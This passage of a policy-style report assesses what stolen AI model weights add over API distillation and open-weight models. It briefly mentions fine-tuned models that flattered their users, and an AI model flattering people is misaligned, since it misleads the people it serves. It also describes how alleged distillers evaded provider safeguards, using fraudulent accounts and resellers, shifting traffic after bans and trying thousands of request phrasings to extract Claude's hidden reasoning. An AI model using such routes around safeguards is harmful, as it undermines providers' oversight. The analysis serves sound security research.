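Settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps are harder to recover. The analysis of gpt-oss suggests using the unused tokens. If weight decay was the only thing that changed their rows, then

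final length = starting length × (1 − learning rate × decay rate)^(number of steps)

If the rows shrank in length from 50 to 2, with an average learning rate of 0.0002 and a decay rate of 0.1, training took about 161,000 steps. With half that learning rate, it took twice as many. The file gives only the final length, so the starting length, learning rate and decay rate have to be guessed or obtained from the developer.

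A commenter on *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* pointed out that the formula also assumes OpenAI applied weight decay to the embedding table and did not reuse the table as the model's head. If it had reused the table, even the embeddings of unused tokens would have changed constantly, because training lowers the logits of tokens that do not come next. It is easy to check whether the file has a separate head, but the file does not show how the developer applied weight decay.

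### Asking another model to read the weights

Researchers have begun to test what strong language models can work out from a network's weights. Takehi and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-6 Astra and reported successes in reading, repairing and writing small networks. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on newly trained networks, and added controls for lucky guesses.

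Claude was good at finding structure. It identified all ten untrained networks, and in all 15 attempts on three small language models it found the attention components that copy earlier text. It was much worse at saying what the networks had learned from. The three language models had trained on Python code, Japanese in Latin letters and English, and Claude answered "English" every time. For networks that control simple simulated machines, it named the standard task that matched the number of inputs and outputs in 47 of 56 attempts, whether or not that task was correct. Kundu concludes that Claude falls back on what is generally likely when the weights do not make the answer clear.

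GPT-6 Astra did better on the language question, getting all six answers right, but it could not tell from the weights alone which of two fine-tuned models flattered its users. Claude could tell in all six of its attempts. Kundu warns against ranking GPT-6 Astra and Claude, because the studies used different networks and numbers of attempts.

The networks in these reading tests were tiny. The largest, the fine-tuned models, had about 100 million trainable weights each, and the three language models had 7 million in the layers that Claude saw. Each weight takes at least 2.6 tokens to print as text, so printing gpt-oss-120b would take about 300 billion tokens. A reader with a programming environment can work on a large file without printing it, as Claude did in several of the experiments, but nobody has yet shown that this reveals how a frontier model was trained. For now, even a confident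 answer about training data from such a reader needs independent evidence.

### Models that have memorised their developer's documents

A developer could also expose its methods more directly by training a model on internal code, research notes or design documents. This might make the model more useful to the company's engineers, but the weights would then be another copy of the know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list model weights among the places where an insight can be embedded, along with code, settings and hardware.

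A thief with the weights can check whether the model has memorised a suspected passage by measuring the probability it assigns to each token. This is more reliable than asking the model about these documents, because its answers might be plausible inventions. If a model gives every token in a 200-token passage a probability of 0.99, the whole passage has a probability of 13 per cent. At 0.3 per token, which is already high for ordinary prose, the figure is about 10⁻¹⁰⁵. A long and specific passage with a probability near 13 per cent is almost certainly memorised. An API customer who gets only text can ask the same question many times and compare the answers, but this is slower and leaves a record with the provider.

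How much of a text a model memorizes depends on how often the text appeared in training. Barbero and colleagues found that a model was more likely to repeat training examples that occurred in several versions, or that resembled text from earlier stages of training. A research note that appeared once among trillions of tokens would probably be hard to recover, but a training guide with dozens of drafts might not be. The thief would also have no list of the documents, so would have to find them by sampling from the model. It is uncertain whether frontier developers train on such material at all.

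### What none of these methods recovers

Banerjee makes the exception for internal documents in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, and otherwise holds that stolen weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". RAND goes further, saying that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. Banerjee's claim is too strong as a general rule, because Barbero and colleagues recovered usable fine-tuning examples from a single file, and Morris and colleagues found good substitutes using two. But most of what the experiments recovered was data or the subject of a fine-tuning run, and very little was about method, which is what RAND means by an algorithmic insight.

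The weights reveal only part of the data pipeline. A thief can get samples that resemble the fine-tuning data and a rough idea of the mix of data used to train the tokenizer. Neither shows how the developer filtered trillions of tokens of web text, which sources it rejected, or the order in which it trained the model on the rest. To train a copy of the filter, the thief would need to know which pages it kept and which it threw away.

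Reinforcement-learning environments also mostly can't be recovered from the weights. The problems that Barbero and colleagues recovered were short maths questions with a known answer, which can be written entirely as text. The model may have memorised the instructions and some of the files from a coding agent's task, but the scoring program usually ran outside the model, and its code was never part of the model's input.

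Someone who has only the final model's weights can learn even less about abandoned experiments, because the weights from those experiments are in other files, if the developer kept them at all. If the developer tried ten ways of balancing the load between experts and used the tenth, the final weights contain evidence of the tenth at most.

Some successful training methods may be just as hard to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention training tricks that leave "no obvious signature" for people observing a system from outside, and the same could be true for someone holding the weights. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with half the computing, the resulting file may look much like one from a run without that improvement, and a thief could not use any of the methods above to determine which of the two they had stolen.

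## How much do stolen weights add to what a rival can get without them?

The gain from a theft is the difference between what a developer could build with the stolen weights and the best it could build from a competitor's API answers, an open-weight model or both. Suppose, with invented scores, that its model would score 80 per cent on a test with the stolen weights, 74 per cent with text from the API and 70 per cent with an open-weight model alone. The theft then adds at most 6 points, and only 4 if the developer can reach 76 per cent by training the open-weight model on the API's text.

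A developer can easily combine the substitutes, because any student model can be trained on text. The developer can get some of the benefit of on-policy distillation by training the student on the closed model's text, then having an open-weight model score the student's own output.

### The campaigns alleged in 2026

In a memo on 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee on China that DeepSeek was still distilling from American models. The Taipei Times (2026), carrying Bloomberg's account of the memo, reports that OpenAI had detected new methods for disguising the practice. OpenAI made the memo public, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article that argues for sanctions, reports that OpenAI alleged in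 the memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs automatically and had routed requests through third parties to get around OpenAI's restrictions. The article adds that Google documented similar attempts against its Gemini models.

Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic says it identified them from internet addresses, request metadata and information from other companies, and that some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

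In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to US senators. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven Chinese companies and gives much higher figures. Anthropic gives all the counts below as minimums.

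| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
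| SenseTime | – | No count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, but the number of training examples was probably much smaller. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their models had written them. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. The June and September figures for Alibaba cover some of the same weeks, so they can't be added together.

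A company can get a model's outputs without having accounts of its own. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from services that resell access.

Three US security agencies made broader accusations in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

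Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies list 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train "R1 and V3", but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month after. DeepSeek released the first V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, so only the older GPT-4 models on the list existed in time for them. The agencies may mean the updated models that DeepSeek later released under both names, but their list doesn't separate the versions. It is therefore poor evidence about how DeepSeek made the original R1, which surprised the industry.

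The agencies also write that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved a model of that class, and it attributes that attempt to Zhipu. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, called the American accusations groundless and stigmatising and urged Washington to stop making them. None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic has shown outsiders its conclusions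 and counts, but not the underlying logs.

### How much did distillation contribute?

Even if the counts are all correct, they don't measure how much the resulting models improved. NSA, CISA and FBI conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, not a supplement to it. That evidence shows how much the companies wanted the data, but not how much they gained from it. Just Security, though strongly in favour of sanctions, acknowledges that the improvement is hard to measure from outside and probably depends on the skill targeted, the student model's design and the company's ability to use the data.

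Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can greatly improve a model's reasoning, coding and tool use with fewer exchanges than the companies collected. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible. DeepSeek produced its distilled R1 models with 800,000 curated examples, which suggests that Alibaba could have discarded more than 99 per cent of its alleged 151 million exchanges and still had enough for a training set as large as DeepSeek's.

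Other evidence points to a smaller contribution. R1 improved at competition maths through reinforcement learning on checkable problems, without imitating a teacher's answers, although its base model may have learned from other models' text earlier. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned in an April memo that distilled products can appear comparable on selected benchmarks. If they fall short elsewhere, benchmark scores exaggerate what distillation achieved.

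Settling the question would require training the same model twice, with and without the harvested text, and comparing the results on tasks unlike those in the text. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models. The campaigns do show that several capable developers thought API answers were worth a lot of trouble. For them, stolen weights would have to improve on a source of training data that was already working.

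### What API defences do

Providers defend against distillation by detecting it, withholding the model's reasoning and changing the answers.

Detection relies on large campaigns looking different from ordinary use. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which is harmless once but suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Its software searches for such patterns and for accounts that seem coordinated. The company can then block requests, ban accounts or ask customers to prove their identity.

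This has interrupted campaigns without ending them. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but still counted 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. When Anthropic banned one group of almost 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic moved to another group. The higher counts in September could mean that distillation increased, that detection improved, or both. Anthropic can count only what it detects, and no independent study has measured how much these systems miss.

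Withholding a model's reasoning should hurt an imitator more, since it was the only defence that had a substantial effect in Jiang's tests. But Anthropic says that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all obtained Claude's reasoning anyway. One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each asking for the reasoning in a different way. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since made Claude summarise its reasoning before responding and restricted what new API customers can change in the middle of a conversation. It is too early to tell how well these changes work.

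NSA, CISA and FBI recommend the last approach, subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. The experiments by Jiang and by Fang and colleagues give little reason for confidence in it. The agencies also write that the companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures. Honest customers may object too. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba* reports that Anthropic initially hid Fable 5's safeguards against distillation and made them visible after developers protested.

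One case suggests that strong safeguards can protect a particular skill in one model, but a rival can still turn to other models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu wanted to learn from Fable's ability in computer security but gave up after the model's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they considered the protection weaker.

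Limits on log probabilities also protect some information about the model itself. A model's head turns a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width, into a score for every token. If the width is 10,000 and the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, every possible list of 200,000 scores is a combination of the same 10,000 basic lists. A customer who could collect complete lists would learn the width, because after about 10,000 lists each new one would be a combination of earlier ones. The lists would also reveal the head, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. A head of that size has 2 billion weights, or 2 per cent of the active parameters of the invented model used in earlier examples. The other layers would remain unknown. Returning at most 20 scores makes it much harder to recover even the width and the head, whereas someone with the weights can read the whole model directly.

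None of these defences works against someone who has stolen the weights, because account checks, request filters and changes to the answers all happen on the provider's servers. Training a model to refuse requests for its reasoning doesn't help either, because anyone running the weights can see the reasoning as the model writes it.

Stolen weights are worth more to a rival when the provider's API is hard to distil. If the API's defences fail, a rival can get most of the useful text without stealing anything, and the weights mainly add cheaper generation, permanent access and the ability to score a student model's writing. Effective defences remove that substitute, which gives a determined competitor a stronger reason to steal the weights.

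### Starting from an open-weight model

The advantage of stolen weights over an open-weight model is that the stolen model is more capable. This difference is usually expressed as a lag, meaning the time between the best closed models reaching a level of ability and the best open ones reaching it.

According to Just Security, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. This is only a rough guide to the lag of open-weight models. Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek's models have open weights and are among the strongest available, but some Chinese models are closed, and American companies release open models too. The current gap may also differ from the average, and the gap for a particular skill could be much longer or close to zero.

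To see what a lag means for a thief, it helps to convert it into computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms triple what a given amount of computing can achieve each year, and that the computing used to train frontier models grows about fivefold each year. Together these multiply "effective" training compute by 15 a year. If followers move along the same path as the leaders, a model that is L months behind has the leader's effective compute divided by

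15^(L / 12)

The table applies this to the invented model, which took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The last column shows how much of that compute a thief gains over someone who downloads the best open model.

| Lag of open-weight models | Leader's advantage in effective compute | Gain from stealing the invented model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 1.6 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 36% |
| 4 months | 2.5 times | 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 59% |
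| 7 months | 4.9 times | 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 79% |
| 12 months | 15 times | 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 93% |

These numbers are only illustrative, because a lag in test scores doesn't convert neatly into an amount of computing. If open models score better on public tests than on real work, the true lag is longer than the measured one, and a theft adds more than the table shows. But some uses don't need the stolen model's extra ability. Small open models did as well as large ones for rewriting web pages, so a theft adds nothing there even with a lag of a year.

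The two substitutes also depend on each other. If distillation through APIs helped Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek's models keep up, then open-weight models are partly derived from closed ones. Better API defences would then make open-weight models lag further behind closed ones, as well as cutting off the direct supply of text. How much further depends on how much distillation contributed, which nobody outside the accused companies knows.

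A model is worth more to a thief before its developer releases it, because rivals can't yet buy its text or download an open-weight model that is as good. Anthropic reports no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which aren't available to the general public. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, and open-weight models match it seven months after release. A thief who takes it on the day of release has seven months before an open model is as good, and rivals can buy its text throughout. A thief who takes it as soon as it is finished has eleven months, and no rival can get its text for the first four.

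Banerjee reaches a similar conclusion in an essay, which he describes as hastily written, on why someone would steal weights. He argues that if open models are only a couple of months behind, a frontier model's weights aren't worth much more than an open model's, but he sees decent value in an unreleased model that can speed up AI research.

### Could a thief sell the model?

Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by offering the stolen model through an API. A country such as Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices, and a company whose unreleased model was stolen could release it and undercut the thief. The company could also prove where the model came from, for example by training it to respond in a special way to a secret phrase and then trying the phrase on the suspect service.

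His argument about price is convincing for a country with few chips, but weaker for a company that already serves millions of customers and has its own data centres. A company can also serve a competitor's answers as its own without stealing weights, as Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did by relaying requests. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers in ten days. Relaying works only until the provider stops it, and the relaying company has to pay for each answer unless it gets access fraudulently. Stolen weights would remove both limits, but the company would be running a model that its owner could recognise.

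Distillation could make the origin less obvious, because a student with its own architecture and tokenizer doesn't contain the stolen weights. The student may still respond to the secret phrase if its training text taught it to, and a statistical test like Chen and Du's might identify it. Banerjee's essay considers only the stolen model, so his doubts about public sale apply less to a student. His argument from open-weight models also applies to a student, because customers have little reason to pay for one that is no better than a free model.

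He also considers a private sale to another government, which he thinks might pay more than $100 million. By comparison, renting the 5 million chip-hours for the invented model's successful training run would cost about $10 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Larger models cost more, but a buyer paying $100 million for the invented one would mostly be paying for the data, the failed experiments, the developer's know-how and the time saved. An open-weight model can supply many of the same things for free a few months later, so the price depends mainly on how urgently the buyer needs the extra ability.

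### Immediate capability and the capacity to build

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish stolen weights, which let a thief use one model, from stolen insights, which let a thief build many. Their example of an insight is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training models on people's preferences between answers. Someone who obtained it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards more useful.

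If the same person had instead stolen a model trained with this technique, they could have run it immediately. They could also have fine-tuned their own models on its answers, which would have passed on some of the benefit. Those models would have learned the results of the feedback, but the thief would not have learned how to collect and use it. To improve on the stolen model's answers, the thief would have had to rediscover the technique or steal again.

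The distinction fits the four ways of building on stolen weights fairly well. A further-trained copy and a distilled student are both finished models, even if they are new ones. Studying the weights could provide insights, but has so far revealed very little about method. Generated data falls in between, since it can help train several models, but the thief doesn't learn from it how to produce better data than the stolen model can.

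Banerjee points out that someone able to steal a developer's weights has probably taken many of its secrets as well. The weights and the secrets would make each other more useful. With the training code and the reinforcement-learning tasks, a thief could continue the developer's training from the stolen checkpoint. A stolen recipe would also be easier to copy correctly with a finished model to compare against at each stage. RAND notes that a thief who lacks the means to apply an insight could still sell it to someone better equipped.

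### Which gains outlast the stolen model?

RAND describes the shelf life of an insight as the time for which it gives its holder an advantage. That advantage can end because something better replaces the insight or someone else discovers it independently. The same applies to whatever a thief builds with stolen weights. A model or data set can remain useful for years, but it stops being an advantage once competitors can get an equally good one without stealing.

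Open models catch up with a distilled student quite soon. Suppose the thief takes a released model when open-weight models are seven months behind it, and spends 44 days on 1,000 chips training the 30-billion-parameter student from the earlier example. If the student is two months of progress behind its teacher, open models will match its scores five months after the theft. The finished student is therefore better than any open model for about three and a half months. It may stay useful for longer because it is cheap to run and suits the thief's chips, though others can also distil small models from open teachers.

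Further training can keep a stolen checkpoint useful for longer, as it did for the open Kimi checkpoint that Cursor improved twice. How long it stays useful depends more on the thief's data and tasks than on the theft. If a better open model appears, the thief can abandon the stolen checkpoint and train the new model on the same data and tasks. The stolen weights would then have been a temporary starting point for work that would have been almost as useful with a legal one.

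Generated data outlasts either kind of model in one respect, because a later model of any design can train on it. A correct solution to a maths problem stays correct, and a coding task with reliable tests remains usable until models solve it every time. Polished answers and unchecked reasoning lose their value sooner, since a better model will write better ones. But neither kind of data gives an advantage over competitors once open models can write the same things, usually at little cost. By then, a thief who has spent seven months training on the data has more experience than competitors, and perhaps a better model to generate the next set. That lead carries over into the next generation only if the thief has enough chips, problems and ways of checking the answers to keep improving.

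Insights from studying the weights vary the most in how much they add. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some give an advantage for only weeks and others might give one for years. For example, knowing the number of experts in a stolen model could save a thief a few experiments on the next model of similar size, but that knowledge would then become outdated. A lasting insight would be worth far more, but a thief would probably find one only in a model that had memorised its developer's internal documents.

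A stolen model can also do some of the research needed to build its successors. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to develop reinforcement-learning environments and study model architectures, and that SenseTime used it to write its distillation software and monitor training. These companies had only API access, so for this kind of work, having a released model's weights would add little beyond privacy and no risk of being banned.

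For an unreleased model, stolen weights could add much more. Banerjee imagines a future model that makes AI research five times as fast. If only the thief and the developer had it for eleven months, the thief would do as much research in that time as in 55 months at the old pace, a gain of 44 months. If the model made research only 20 per cent faster, the thief would gain about two months. Both calculations assume that the thief has enough computing power to run the experiments the model proposes. Banerjee thinks such a theft could let a lagging country leapfrog its rivals. But the developer would be using the same model, so the thief could catch up with everyone who lacked it but would need more chips or better ideas to overtake the developer.
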